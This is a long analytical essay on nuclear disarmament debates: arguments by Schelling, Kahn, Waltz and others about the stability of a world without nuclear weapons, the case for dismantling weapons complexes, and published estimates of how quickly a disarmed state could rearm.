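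Kahn was describing preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, whereas Schelling's governments fear losing a war that has started or is about to start. Kahn's leading state may be in no immediate danger, but it will soon lose its advantage. It may not even have to attack, because Kahn thought, in his 1984 book, that the side that mobilized best might become strong enough to stop its opponent from taking military or diplomatic initiatives. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, so a temporary lead does not make preventive war inevitable.

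Kahn favoured keeping some weapons because a modest violation matters less between armed states. He argued that a country can correct a violation only if its military effect is small as a percentage of the existing balance. Suppose two countries have 500 warheads each and one reveals another 20 that it has hidden. Its arsenal has grown by 4 per cent, and the other country still has 500 warheads with which to retaliate. If both had disarmed, the country without the hidden 20 would have no warheads with which to retaliate. Kahn concluded that total disarmament depends almost absolutely on nobody cheating at all.

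This argument also counts against very small arsenals, because it favours ones big enough to withstand a surprise. Physics Today's *Will the world be a safer place without nuclear weapons* reports a warning by Stephen Younger, a former associate director at Los Alamos, that the United States could become vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack if it had 100 or fewer weapons. An enemy might calculate that it could survive retaliation by the remaining American forces. Missile defences could raise this threshold. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, cite the physicist George Lewis, who expects instability once the largest nuclear powers have fewer than 500 weapons each, unless governments limit the spread of defences. If defences spread, states would want more warheads to be sure that some got through.

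The political scientist Charles Glaser returned to the problem in a 2008 paper, "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited". Schelling listed it among the few recent works that openly questioned the goal of total disarmament.

Most of these sceptics would still accept large reductions. Waltz wrote that the United States had far more warheads than deterrence required. He thought cuts would leave military relations between states unchanged as long as each could still retaliate after being attacked, but that cuts beyond that point would make the world more dangerous.

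### States that fear conventional defeat

Some governments might prefer a nuclear balance to disarmament, although Schell assumed that no violator would want to bring that balance back. Ford imagines a country that fears a neighbour with much stronger conventional forces. If the country builds nuclear weapons, the neighbour may build them too, but the country can now deter an invasion that it could not have defeated. The neighbour's ability to rebuild would therefore do little to discourage the country from rearming. Ford adds that a government might want nuclear weapons for prestige, or to deter chemical or biological attack.

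President George W. Bush named Iraq, Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil" in 2002 and ordered the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Waltz argued that Iran and North Korea then had to believe they might be next. He thought neither could hope to build a conventional defence against the Americans, and that only nuclear weapons could dissuade the United States. If every country gave up nuclear weapons, American conventional superiority would matter more, and weaker states would have more reason to cheat. Reppy and Kelleher, who are more sympathetic to disarmament, also expect advanced conventional weapons to become a major source of instability unless states improve their relations.

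This is a serious problem for weaponless deterrence because it concerns the states most likely to break an agreement. It is also a problem for deterrence with finished weapons, since North Korea built its bombs when the United States already had thousands. A state that is frightened enough may seek nuclear weapons whether its enemies have them already or only have the factories to make them.

Miles (2018), in *Facing the central questions of nuclear disarmament*, argues that the world cannot safely pursue abolishing nuclear weapons without also working to remove the reasons for having them. If he is right, states would have to settle many of the quarrels that Schell hoped to leave alone.

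### Objections to zero as a goal

In *The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy*, Brown and Deutch (2007) objected to abolition even as a distant aim. Harold Brown had been President Carter's secretary of defense, and John Deutch had been President Clinton's CIA director. They argued that the United States should have nuclear weapons as long as serious political differences divide nations and someone could build a bomb. Countries that disarmed under pressure could secretly keep a few weapons or a standby capacity to make some quickly. Schell wanted to permit such a capacity, but Brown and Deutch saw it as one reason there was no realistic path to abolition.

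Brown and Deutch also denied that an American promise to disarm would change what other governments wanted. North Korea, Iran, India, Pakistan and Israel would continue to judge nuclear weapons by their own security. Governments that had given up weapons or weapons programmes, from South Korea to Libya, had done so because of incentives, penalties and changes in how they saw their situation. Brown and Deutch thought a stated goal of zero could even get in the way of useful measures. They suggested a test ban that states would renew every five years, which they thought Congress might accept, but they expected supporters of complete abolition to hold out for a permanent ban.

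Schelling was more tolerant of the goal, allowing that it might encourage reductions and help the nuclear powers appear to keep their commitments under the NPT. Brown and Deutch thought reductions could be justified without it and wanted the American stockpile to fall well below the roughly 8,000 weapons it then held.

The sceptics compare disarmament with present-day deterrence, so their case also depends on how dangerous deterrence is. In the Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal*, a supporter of abolition complained that defenders of existing forces were winning the argument by default. Russia and the United States each had enough weapons on high alert to destroy the other, and the writer attributed their survival so far to luck. Reppy and Kelleher describe a related criticism by Benoît Pelopidas, who argues that Schelling confused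 chance with risk. Governments can estimate and manage risk but not chance, and Pelopidas thinks the confusion made nuclear deterrence seem more controllable than it was.

Schelling's nervous world might still be worse than this one, but the difference is also smaller than it looked when he wrote in 2009. He saw no sign then of an arms race among the nuclear powers and did not want to give up what he called the "nuclear quiet". By 2017, according to Reppy and Kelleher, all five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT were modernising their arsenals, while India, Pakistan and North Korea were adding weapons. New START has since expired.

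### Why Waltz thought factories could not deter

Schelling and Kahn described dangers that could arise in any disarmed world. Waltz (1997), in *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*, objected separately to states relying on factories for protection. In passages that Ford quotes, he replied to Schell that factories cannot stop other factories from making weapons and that only the weapons can deter. He called Schell's version of deterrence "deterrence one step removed".

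A country with finished weapons can threaten to destroy an attacker, but one with only a factory can threaten only to build weapons later, and a violator may expect to achieve its aims before then. Waltz also believed that nuclear weapons had kept the peace between the great powers since 1945. If he was right, a return to nuclear deterrence would hardly punish a violator.

He illustrated the delay with the "Hamburg grab", a Cold War scenario in which an aggressor seizes a valuable piece of territory and then stops. Suppose the victim loses a city in the first week and needs six months to rebuild its weapons. Once it has rebuilt them, it must decide whether to risk nuclear war to get the city back, and the aggressor may reasonably doubt that it will. Some experts at the American weapons laboratories similarly told Ford that an aggressor could plan a short war that would end before its victim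 could rearm.

Finished weapons do not fully solve this problem, because a government may be unwilling to use them over one city. Ford accepts that nuclear deterrence is generally weak against small attacks. But a victim with finished weapons can at least make the aggressor worry about nuclear retaliation from the first day, while one with only factories must hold out with conventional forces until it has rearmed.

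### Protecting allies

The United States promises to defend allies such as Japan with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy known as extended deterrence. Waltz recalled that many people doubted this promise even when the country had many thousands of warheads, and that American officials worried constantly about its credibility. He thought deterrence by latency was already shaky for a country defending its own territory, and that it would "find no credit abroad" as a way to protect others.

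Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz disagreed in their 2010 conference paper. They proposed that countries unable to rebuild nuclear weapons could ally with former nuclear powers that had kept the ability, an arrangement they called "plausible and effective".

How useful a protector's promise to rebuild its nuclear weapons would be depends on what its ally fears. If the ally's enemy starts to build nuclear weapons, a protector able to build them equally fast can keep the enemy's monopoly short. The promise is less useful against a conventional invasion, because the enemy might occupy the ally's capital while the protector was still assembling its first warheads. Drell and Jeanloz therefore have a better answer to nuclear blackmail than to the Hamburg grab, which the protector would need troops and aircraft that could arrive quickly to counter.

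Some allies could also build their own weapons. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, went to Tokyo to reassure the Japanese government. The foreign minister, Taro Aso, then said that Japan was "absolutely not considering" nuclear weapons, because Rice had assured him that the alliance would work. The United States could back that assurance with a large arsenal. If it had only the factories to rebuild one, Japan might rely on its own advanced nuclear industry instead, adding another country to any race to rearm.

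### A competition in readiness

Waltz expected countries with virtual arsenals to "worry incessantly" that their rivals could rebuild faster. Even a government with no wish to rearm would have reason to shorten its rebuild time, and its rivals would then have reason to shorten theirs. The analyst Brad Roberts feared that such preparations would spread to more countries and make "wildfire" proliferation possible. One country's decision to rearm could then lead many others to do the same.

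Peter Wilson, who had helped design RAND's virtual abolition plan, asked what president would restart weapons production, except against the most extraordinary threat, if doing so would cause countries around the world to arm. Schell counted on the fear of general rearmament to restrain a violator, but Wilson's question suggests that the same fear could keep the victim from responding. A violator that expected such restraint might go ahead.

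In 2009 Schelling criticised proposals to keep warheads apart from their missiles and bombers, because separation gives an enemy more ways to disable each weapon. The enemy can destroy the bomber, the stored warhead or the means of moving one to the other. If many warheads are in one depot, a single attack may disable them all. Inspecting the depots would also reveal their locations. These objections apply to virtual arsenals made of stored parts, including designs like Mazarr's.

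Ford doubts that states can avoid the wider competition by renouncing deliberate preparations to rebuild, because civil nuclear technology is spreading anyway. He suggests that keeping the capacity to rebuild might be the "least worst" choice for former nuclear powers. Banning that capacity would end much of the contest over how fast states could rebuild, but it would not remove the danger Schelling described unless rebuilding from civil industry took so long that a war would probably end first.

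## The case for dismantling the capacity as well as the weapons

If the capacity to rebuild would make disarmed states race each other, they could give up the capacity too. A government that needed five or ten years to make its first bombs could not expect to have them before a crisis was over, so it would have less reason to start. On this view, a disarmed world is safe only if the ability to rearm declines after the last warhead is gone. Supporters want states to demolish the plants, find other work for the specialists and close the organisations that could build an arsenal, though they accept that people will still know how nuclear weapons work.

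### Virtual arsenals as a permanent state

The political scientist Harald Müller replied to the same study by George Perkovich and James Acton that Schell had discussed. In *The Importance of Framework Conditions*, he called virtual arsenals "a bad idea" if states meant to keep them permanently. He was willing to consider a virtual arsenal as a stage on the way to abolition, provided that governments had a clear plan for dismantling it.

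Müller hoped that the major powers would form a security community, whose members regard war with one another as unthinkable. A government that keeps crews ready to rebuild its weapons has to assume that such a war could come at any time. Like Waltz, Müller expected rivals to compete over who could rebuild fastest. He thought this competition could become highly unstable once each side suspected the other of being slightly closer to usable weapons, and that the danger of a first strike might even exceed anything in the Cold War. Waltz, however, concluded that states should keep some weapons.

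Perkovich and Acton had noted that a virtual arsenal would need people to look after it. Müller argued, based on the behaviour of past and present weapons complexes, that these people would ask for more money, press for faster rebuilding and probably favour a return to real weapons. The American experience offers some support, since the weapons laboratories gained a large research programme when explosive testing stopped. But the testing did stop, so a government can sometimes satisfy such people without giving them everything they want.

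Permanent virtual arsenals would also preserve an inequality between states. The NPT recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and it does not subject them to the inspections its other members must accept. If an abolition treaty let the former nuclear powers keep pits and weapons laboratories, they might be weeks from a bomb while countries that had never built one were still forbidden to prepare. The treaty could instead let every country make the same preparations, but dozens of governments might then acquire weapons laboratories for the first time.

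Müller thought it was a mistake to assume that governments close to zero would still want this insurance, and equally unwise to design the last stage of abolition around present fears. He expected disarmament to take a generation or longer and to change relations between the states taking part. In 1986 the Soviet Union made a political commitment to admit foreign observers to its military manoeuvres. Experts recognised this as a momentous change, but none predicted that it would end in German unification.

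Müller wanted the great powers to form a concert like the one that kept the peace among Europe's great powers for more than a generation after the Napoleonic wars. Its members would treat one another as equals, give up strategies that depend on military superiority, renounce the unilateral use of force and consult more closely as a crisis approached. They would also have to act together against any state that broke the rules, using force in extreme cases. When Müller wrote, soon after Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, he admitted that the world was a long way from this, and it is further away now. His argument gives friendly powers good reasons not to keep virtual arsenals, but it doesn't show how rivals could do without them.

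### How a weapons complex comes apart

Ritchie gives a more detailed account of how a state might lose the capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons. He draws on research into how large technical systems, such as electricity networks, grow and decline.

In his framework, a nuclear weapons complex has four kinds of element. The first is materials, including plants, tools and plutonium, and the second is competencies, the skills of the people who use them. The third is meanings, the shared beliefs about what the weapons are for, such as deterring an enemy or showing that a country is a great power. The fourth is institutions, which range from laboratories to military commands. These elements stay connected only because people keep working at it. Officials fund programmes and win over politicians, and laboratories recruit and train new staff.

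When that work stops, the connections break before the elements disappear. A laboratory may close and its machinists take other jobs, but the machinists, tools and drawings still exist. Ritchie borrows the term "weak decline" for this condition, which a government can reverse fairly easily. In "strong decline", the elements themselves are gone because the state has destroyed its materials, the skilled people have died and the law forbids the work. The state would then have to reinvent its weapons.

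Governments can also make the decline harder to reverse by creating new institutions to manage it. Treaties, inspectorates and programmes to employ former weapons scientists give people a stake in disarmament, and a government that wanted to rearm would have to overcome these institutions. The public may also come to regard nuclear weapons as shameful. Ritchie compares them with slavery and chemical warfare, which could in principle become acceptable again in a country like Britain, but only after social changes that are hard to imagine. He expects resistance to disarmament because military plans, careers and sometimes a country's idea of itself depend on the weapons.

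No established nuclear power has disarmed, so Ritchie looks for signs of this process in the United States after the Cold War. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the main reason for the arsenal. Senior officials paid less attention to it, nuclear careers in the armed forces became less attractive, and the weapons laboratories struggled to recruit and keep senior staff. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which had made pits, closed after years of safety and environmental problems. Its closure left the government little choice but to stop making the W88 warhead for submarine missiles. By one estimate, moving the lost capabilities elsewhere would take at least twelve years.

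Critics called the process "self-imposed structural disarmament", although nobody had decided that the United States should disarm. The government eventually spent heavily to stop it. The episode supports Ritchie's claim that a neglected weapons complex decays, but it also shows that a government can repair the damage if it becomes alarmed early enough.

In Ritchie's terms, a virtual arsenal is an attempt to keep a complex in weak decline indefinitely. He doubts that governments could do this for long, and his best evidence is the American effort to stay ready for nuclear testing. In 1993 the Clinton administration ordered the Department of Energy to be able to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, ran exercises and kept a list of retired experts they could recall. John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos,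 wrote that testing would still have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed", and in 2021 a later report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet its deadlines. The test teams had dispersed after the last test in 1992, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse.

The evidence is less clear than that quotation suggests. In 2017 the Department of Energy planned on six to ten months for a simple test if the government waived some of the usual procedures. A state that relied for its survival on being able to rebuild its weapons would probably spend more on readiness than the United States spent on a test site it hoped never to use. The case shows that readiness can decline quickly when it is a low priority, but a frightened government might do better.

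### What France closed

France has deliberately closed part of its weapons complex. It shut the plants that made material for its weapons, plutonium at Marcoule and enriched uranium at Pierrelatte. Between 1996 and 1998 it also dismantled its test sites in French Polynesia.

According to Mayhew and colleagues, the French government told the 2010 NPT review conference that these measures were irreversible, which amounted to a political promise not to rebuild. It had invited a mission from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the Pacific site, and it showed the production plants to diplomats, independent experts and foreign journalists. North Korea was much less open when it announced the destruction of its Punggye-ri test site in 2018. It admitted only journalists, did not declare the destruction irreversible, and was later suspected of rebuilding the site.

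France eliminated some of the materials in Ritchie's framework but kept most of the other elements. It still has warheads, a stock of weapons material, weapons laboratories and a civil industry that enriches uranium and reprocesses used fuel. The closures would slow a French government that wanted a much larger arsenal, but they are weaker evidence of how long a disarmed France would take to rearm.

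Other governments broadly accepted the French declaration without intrusive inspections, perhaps because France remained a nuclear power and a secret plant would have changed little. A disarmed country would face more suspicion. Mayhew and colleagues asked officials whether a political declaration could give enough assurance that a disarming state was not rebuilding its military plants. Most officials from non-nuclear states said no, as did two of the three from nuclear-weapon states.

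### Nine measures and their price

In a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Mayhew and colleagues compare how much confidence each disarmament measure would give with its feasibility. They rate each measure by how much harder it would make rearmament. They discuss the technical, political and financial obstacles but don't score feasibility.

| Measure | Effect on irreversibility | Estimated time to rebuild | Main obstacle |
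|---|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads from missiles and aircraft, and disable these | Limited | No figure; technically easy to reverse | Disabling them would weaken conventional forces |
| Monitor stored warheads and pits | Limited | No figure; technically easy to reverse | Storage sites are highly secret |
| Destroy pits | Moderate | Months to a year if a pit factory still works, otherwise years | Inspectors must not see weapon designs |
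| Stop making pits | Moderate | Months or years for 10 to 100 pits | Secret production is hard to detect |
| Destroy or disable pit factories | Significant | Several years | Small hidden workshops, perhaps with 3D printers |
| Dispose of weapons uranium and plutonium | Significant | At least two to five years more | No agreed and affordable method for plutonium |
| Close military enrichment and reprocessing plants and plutonium reactors | Significant | About five years more, or less with a civil industry | Converted plants need continued inspection |
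| Stop funding weapons laboratories | Significant | No figure | Research and its funding are hard to monitor |
| Close civil enrichment and reprocessing plants too | Significant | Five to ten years more, perhaps longer, for a few dozen weapons | Countries that depend on nuclear power would resist |

Adding these times together would overstate the delay, because a state could rebuild a pit factory and an enrichment plant at the same time. The measures still reinforce one another, and together they may make disarmament much harder to reverse than any one would alone.

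The most effective measures are often the hardest to agree on, but not always. Destroying pit factories would add years to the rebuild time without affecting anyone's electricity supply. Disposing of highly enriched uranium is fairly cheap, because power companies will buy the diluted product. Plutonium is harder to dispose of. In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed making weapons plutonium about as hard to recover as the plutonium in used reactor fuel. Used fuel contains so much more plutonium that the former military stock would then add little to the danger. The Academy estimated that even the fastest methods would take the United States and Russia at least a decade, and these methods later proved more complicated than it had expected.

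Inspection can also be hard to negotiate and expensive. Under the agreement to turn Russian weapons uranium into reactor fuel, American monitors could not watch the Russians dismantle the weapons or cut up the uranium cores, but they could take radiation measurements between the stages. The United States had at one point wanted more intrusive measures, which might have prevented any agreement. In 1997 the Department of Energy estimated that a first monitoring visit to one American plant, Pantex in Texas, would cost between $2.5 million and $12 million, depending on how thorough it was.

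Mayhew and colleagues report an argument that closing the laboratories might make a government more likely to start a secret weapons programme, by leaving it no open way to reverse its disarmament. They still consider closure significant, because it would make rearmament more expensive and politically riskier.

The study also used sixteen off-the-record interviews and an anonymous survey to find out what governments would accept. Officials from three of the five nuclear-weapon states and from fourteen other countries took part. The sample is small, so the results are useful mainly for showing where governments disagree.

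Both the nuclear-weapon states and the non-nuclear states generally preferred a binding treaty with verification for most of the nine measures. One official said everything not prohibited is permitted, so treaties should codify everything as early as possible. The non-nuclear states were almost evenly divided over whether they would trust a converted weapons laboratory without international monitoring, and two of the three nuclear-weapon states said they would not. Two-thirds of the non-nuclear states thought the disarming countries alone should pay for verification, but all three nuclear-weapon states thought the others had an interest in contributing. An official from one nuclear-weapon state said the discussion today is about limiting arsenals, not reducing them.

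### People who know how

After a plant is demolished, its former staff still have skills that another employer or government might want. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries helped its weapons scientists find civilian work. Ritchie describes programmes that included science centres in Moscow and Kyiv and an effort to bring commercial businesses to Russia's closed nuclear cities. He treats them as examples of institutions created to manage the end of a weapons complex, though their immediate purpose was to stop expertise and material from spreading.

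A country that abolished its arsenal would need similar programmes, and the kind of work they offered would affect how much weapons expertise survived. People working in a civil enrichment plant would keep practising some of the skills needed to make weapons. Mayhew and colleagues point to the American laboratories' later work on supercomputers and the human genome, which employed their scientists' abilities on problems mostly unrelated to bomb design. These scientists could presumably return to weapons work, but they would be less practised and would not be training successors.

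An abolition treaty might need to keep some weapons experts working in their field. One official whom Mayhew and colleagues interviewed recommended that the IAEA recruit former weapons experts as inspectors, since they would know what to look for. If inspections continued for decades, someone would have to train replacements. Müller's warning about the keepers of virtual arsenals would apply less strongly to these inspectors, because their jobs would depend on disarmament lasting. But they would still preserve some of the knowledge that supporters of dismantlement want to fade. It might be safer for an international body to employ them than for their own defence ministries to.

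### Can disarmament be irreversible?

At the 2000 NPT review conference, the treaty's members agreed that a "principle of irreversibility" should apply to nuclear disarmament, and they repeated the commitment in 2010. Ford calls such irreversibility "simply a fiction". People built nuclear weapons from scratch once, he argues, and could do it again much more easily, because everyone now knows it is possible and many people understand the basics. He thinks demanding the impossible is pointless, and he compares permanent disarmament to avoiding sin, which people do better if they admit they will not be perfect.

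Ritchie accepts that a state determined to rebuild at any cost could probably succeed. He calls irreversibility a "regulative ideal", Immanuel Kant's term for a standard that people can approach but never reach. Following a 2018 paper by the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, he distinguishes "total irreversibility" from an "adequate" level that states could achieve in practice. Mayhew and colleagues make a similar point by comparing irreversibility with arms control, which has never had perfect verification.

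So the two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Ford himself says the difficulty, time and cost of rearmament are matters of degree. His complaint about the word is reasonable, because it appears to describe something no treaty can achieve. A treaty would be clearer if it named the plants that states had to destroy and the intended rebuild time.

Ford's point about building the bomb again also raises the more practical question of how long dismantlement would delay rearmament. Mayhew and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project produced its first weapons in about four years with almost no existing nuclear plants or knowledge. A rich industrial country willing to make a comparable effort might therefore rebuild a few weapons in four years or less, however thoroughly it had disarmed. Dismantlement would still force it to make that effort, which would be enormous and hard to hide.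 A modern arsenal of compact thermonuclear warheads would also take longer to build than a few crude bombs. But dismantlement probably wouldn't delay rearmament by decades, as some hope.

Analysts still disagree about whether a longer rebuild time is desirable. Ford thinks it depends on the circumstances, and that states should first settle the rivalries that make them want nuclear weapons. Müller also puts political relations first, but he disagrees about what to do in the meantime because he fears that a permanent capacity to rebuild would prevent those relations from improving.

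Mayhew and colleagues still rely partly on Schell's mechanism, since they think the strongest sanction against a violator is the prospect that other states will rearm. Those states would take longer to rearm if they had dismantled their plants and lost their specialists. Supporters of full dismantlement therefore have to show that it would slow the violator at least as much as the other states, or that those states could stop the violator in some other way.

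### What to do about civil enrichment and reprocessing

The NPT and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons both recognise an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The 2017 treaty also requires states to eliminate their weapons programmes or convert them irreversibly, but a state could comply with such a treaty and still keep an enrichment plant capable of making bomb material. Ritchie says that limits on civil plants would make disarmament as irreversible as possible, but he does not claim that a lasting agreement must include them.

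Even if a state keeps its civil nuclear plant, it may still be worth dismantling its weapons facilities. To rearm, the state would have to obtain fissile material and turn it into weapons. It can prepare for both at once, so the rebuild time depends mainly on the slower task. If the civil plant could produce enough material in six months, but rebuilding a pit factory and training the staff took three years, rearming would take about three years. The civil plant would determine the rebuild time only if the weapons work took less than six months, as it might if the state had hidden workshops or wanted just a few crude bombs.

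This argument is weaker when countries are compared with each other. Even after every state had closed its military plants, states with civil enrichment or reprocessing could rearm sooner than states without. A country worried about a neighbour's enrichment plant would have a reason to build its own, and could say it was for producing power-station fuel. Some states might also want to keep making highly enriched uranium for submarine reactors. A treaty that allowed these activities could reproduce the competition Müller feared from virtual arsenals, with civil plants taking the place of weapons laboratories.

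The non-nuclear states in the Vienna study were evenly split on whether to restrict the nuclear fuel cycle, while two of the three nuclear-weapon states were in favour. Supporters mostly wanted a limit on enrichment levels and a ban on reprocessing, applied to every country. One non-nuclear state wanted to phase out nuclear power altogether.

A reprocessing ban would be the easier part to defend, because most reactors can run without reprocessed fuel. It would close one route to plutonium, although countries could still try to extract it from their used fuel. A limit on enrichment would leave the centrifuges in place, so a government could break the limit whenever it decided to rearm. Reactors that run on natural uranium don't need enrichment, but they also produce plutonium.

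Supporters of dismantlement have to either propose abolishing national enrichment everywhere, and say who would then supply reactor fuel, or accept that some countries will always be closer to a bomb than others. If they accept this, their case depends on how much longer it takes to rebuild the weapons plants and skills than to make the fissile material.

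## How quickly could a disarmed state rebuild?

Published estimates of how long a country would need to make nuclear weapons range from a few days to well over ten years. They conflict less than this range suggests because they are for different tasks. An estimate of a few days is for a country reassembling stored parts, while the longest figures are averages for countries that had to learn how to produce fissile material. Some estimates are for one crude bomb, and others are for an arsenal of several hundred warheads.

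In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan (2010) asked whether disarmed states would need five days, five weeks, five months or five years to rearm. He found that political scientists studying the question mostly neglected the technology, while engineers neglected the politics.

He also traced how a popular estimate became distorted. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons. He added that if they also had the fissile material, the world was relying mainly on their good intentions. Others repeated the number without the condition about fissile material. In 2005 Greenpeace claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months".

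Academic counts had a similar fault. In the 1990s Richard Stoll updated an older list of countries capable of building a bomb, based on industrial indicators such as steel and nitric acid production. He counted 48 for 1992, but he assumed that any country could buy uranium. A 2007 dataset by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and would test a weapon five years later. Sagan concluded that these lists measured whether a country could eventually build a bomb without foreign help, but gave little indication of how soon.

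### Estimates by starting point

More useful estimates begin with what a country already has. Sagan reviews two of the most detailed. *Swords from Plowshares* (1977), by a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, divided countries without nuclear weapons into three groups. Nine, including Japan and West Germany, had advanced nuclear industries and access to fissile material. Another fifteen had a reactor, but their plutonium was still inside the used fuel. The rest had no nuclear industry. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues divided a country's first uranium weapon programme into 196 tasks and worked out how long the whole programme would take.

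*Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox 2026), a Union of Concerned Scientists paper, considers how fast the United States and Russia could enlarge their forces now that New START has expired. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann gave the news site Mahoning Matters a time estimate for a state that already has enough fissile material. The Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso reports an estimate from unnamed American officials for a developed country with its own nuclear fuel industry.

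| What the country has | Estimated time | Who made the estimate, and for what case |
|---|---|---|
| Finished warheads in storage | Hundreds more deployed within weeks; twice the deployed force within a few years | Knox, for the United States and Russia, neither of which has disarmed |
| Warheads and missiles in parts | A few dozen weapons in days or weeks | Mazarr in 1997, according to Ford; all the main components are in store |
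| A few warheads and a large production complex | Many hundreds, or even two thousand, in months | Molander and Wilson in 1993, according to Ford; the government has planned for it in advance |
| Fissile material but no pits | Months to a year with a working pit factory, otherwise years | Mayhew and colleagues, for a former nuclear power |
| Fissile material but no earlier weapons | 6 to 12 months | Fuhrmann, in Mahoning Matters; an aircraft delivers the bomb |
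| Fissile material and an advanced nuclear industry | 1 year | Wohlstetter's team, according to Sagan; the remaining steps run in parallel |
| A civil fuel industry that includes enrichment | At least 1 year | Unnamed US officials, in Espreso |
| A reactor and used fuel, but no reprocessing plant | 4 years | Wohlstetter's team, according to Sagan |
| A prototype enrichment plant | 216 weeks, or about 4 years | Harney and colleagues, according to Sagan; the state has just left the NPT |
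| Uranium concentrate only | 338 weeks for six weapons, or 260 in a crash programme | Harney and colleagues, according to Sagan |
| No nuclear industry | 6 years or more | Wohlstetter's team, according to Sagan |

These figures are not equally reliable. Molander and Wilson's "months" was a target for planners, and no country has tried to meet it. The officials in Espreso's report are anonymous and gave only a minimum. Harney's estimate for a state with an enrichment plant is four times as long, perhaps partly because a prototype produces much less than a full-sized plant.

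Wohlstetter's team and Harney both based their estimates on American experience. Sagan points out that this could make the estimates too short, because it assumes that every government would run its programme as competently as the United States did. It could also make them too long. Harney's schedule includes 24 weeks to build a mock-up that shows whether the weapon fits its delivery vehicle and 40 weeks to finalise the design, but a government in a hurry might cut much of this, or might have finished some of it in secret before the scheduled work began.

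Some of the estimates apply less to a former nuclear power than to a country building its first bomb. Elena Sokova of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation told Mahoning Matters that missiles, submarines and strategic bombers take years to develop. But a disarmed Russia or America would probably still have them.

A country that had only just disarmed would also be near the top of the table, since it would normally still have its old pits in storage. *Setting the Deadline for Nuclear Weapon Destruction* (2019) favours a stricter standard from the former weapon designer Theodore Taylor, under which a warhead counts as destroyed only if its major components would have to be refabricated before they could be used in another warhead. It also estimates that dismantling the nearly 14,000 warheads in existence in 2019 would take about ten years at the historical average of roughly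 1,400 a year. In most nuclear powers, the plant that takes warheads apart also assembles them, so these countries would finish disarming with a working assembly plant and a crew with years of recent practice.

### Steps in parallel and in sequence

Wohlstetter's team assumed that a country with a reactor but no reprocessing plant could work on the weapon while building the plant. The programme would therefore take four years, the same as the plant alone. Sagan pointed out that the team never explained how the country could make plutonium metal before the plant had produced any plutonium. Some of the weapon work would have to wait, so the programme would take longer than four years.

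The time a disarmed state needs to rebuild is the length of the critical path, which is project planners' term for the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence. Work done in parallel with those steps adds no time.

The example below is of a disarmed country that has destroyed its pits, its fissile material and the plants that made them. The durations are invented, but the two longest are consistent with the ranges that Mayhew and colleagues give.

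| Step | When it can start | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Restore production of fissile material | At once | 60 |
| Rebuild the pit factory and train its staff | At once | 36 |
| Recover a design and make the other parts | At once | 24 |
| Make the first pit | When the material and the factory are both ready | 6 |
| Assemble and check the first weapon | When the pit and the other parts are ready | 3 |

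The country would have its first weapon after 69 months: 60 for the material, six for the pit and three for assembly. The durations of all the steps add up to 129 months, or nearly eleven years, but the first three steps run at the same time. The pit factory would be ready after three years and stand idle for the next two.

If the country had kept enough fissile material, it would avoid a five-year task but save only two years, because it would still have to wait for the pit factory. Its first weapon would take 45 months. If it had usable pits in storage, it would be waiting for the other parts, and the first weapon would take 27 months. With both pits and parts in storage, it would take three months.

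In this example, demolishing the pit factory adds 18 months to the rebuild time of a country that kept its fissile material. It adds nothing for a country without material, because the new factory would be finished by the time the material was ready. Building the factory in half the time would likewise save 18 months only for a country that already had material. To rebuild even faster, that country would also have to speed up the other parts of the work.

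Real projects would tend to run later than this arithmetic suggests. When two tasks of similar length must both finish before the next can begin, the project waits for whichever finishes later. A planner who uses the average duration of each task will therefore underestimate how long the whole project will take.

Schelling's schedule also covers the weapons that follow the first. If the pit factory makes one pit a month after the first, the country with stored material would take 54 months to reach ten weapons, the number at which Mayhew and colleagues consider a state rearmed, and more than forty years to reach 500. A larger factory would produce weapons faster but would probably take longer to build, so a government might have to choose between getting its first weapon early and getting many weapons soon.

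### How long first programmes took

Early nuclear powers built their first weapons in a few years. The Manhattan Project took about four, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. Britain decided to build one in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. China, which was much poorer, started its programme in 1955 and tested a bomb in 1964.

Other countries have needed longer than that just to produce fissile material. Sagan reproduces the results of a 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, which covered abandoned and failed efforts as well as successful ones. Eighteen countries had taken an interest in enriching uranium with centrifuges, and seven had produced enriched uranium. The average time was eight years to a pilot plant and fourteen to significant production. Nineteen countries had taken an interest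 in reprocessing, and thirteen had succeeded. The average time was six years to a pilot plant and ten to significant production.

These averages are longer than the complete bomb programmes of the early nuclear powers, mainly because the countries differed in wealth, urgency and the help they received. Sagan doubts that averages across such different countries can predict much. Governments have tightened export controls since the first programmes, which slows newcomers, but smuggling networks have helped some of them. No country has built nuclear weapons without help from others. Even the United States had scientists from Germany and from allied countries, and the Soviet Union had spies in other countries' programmes.

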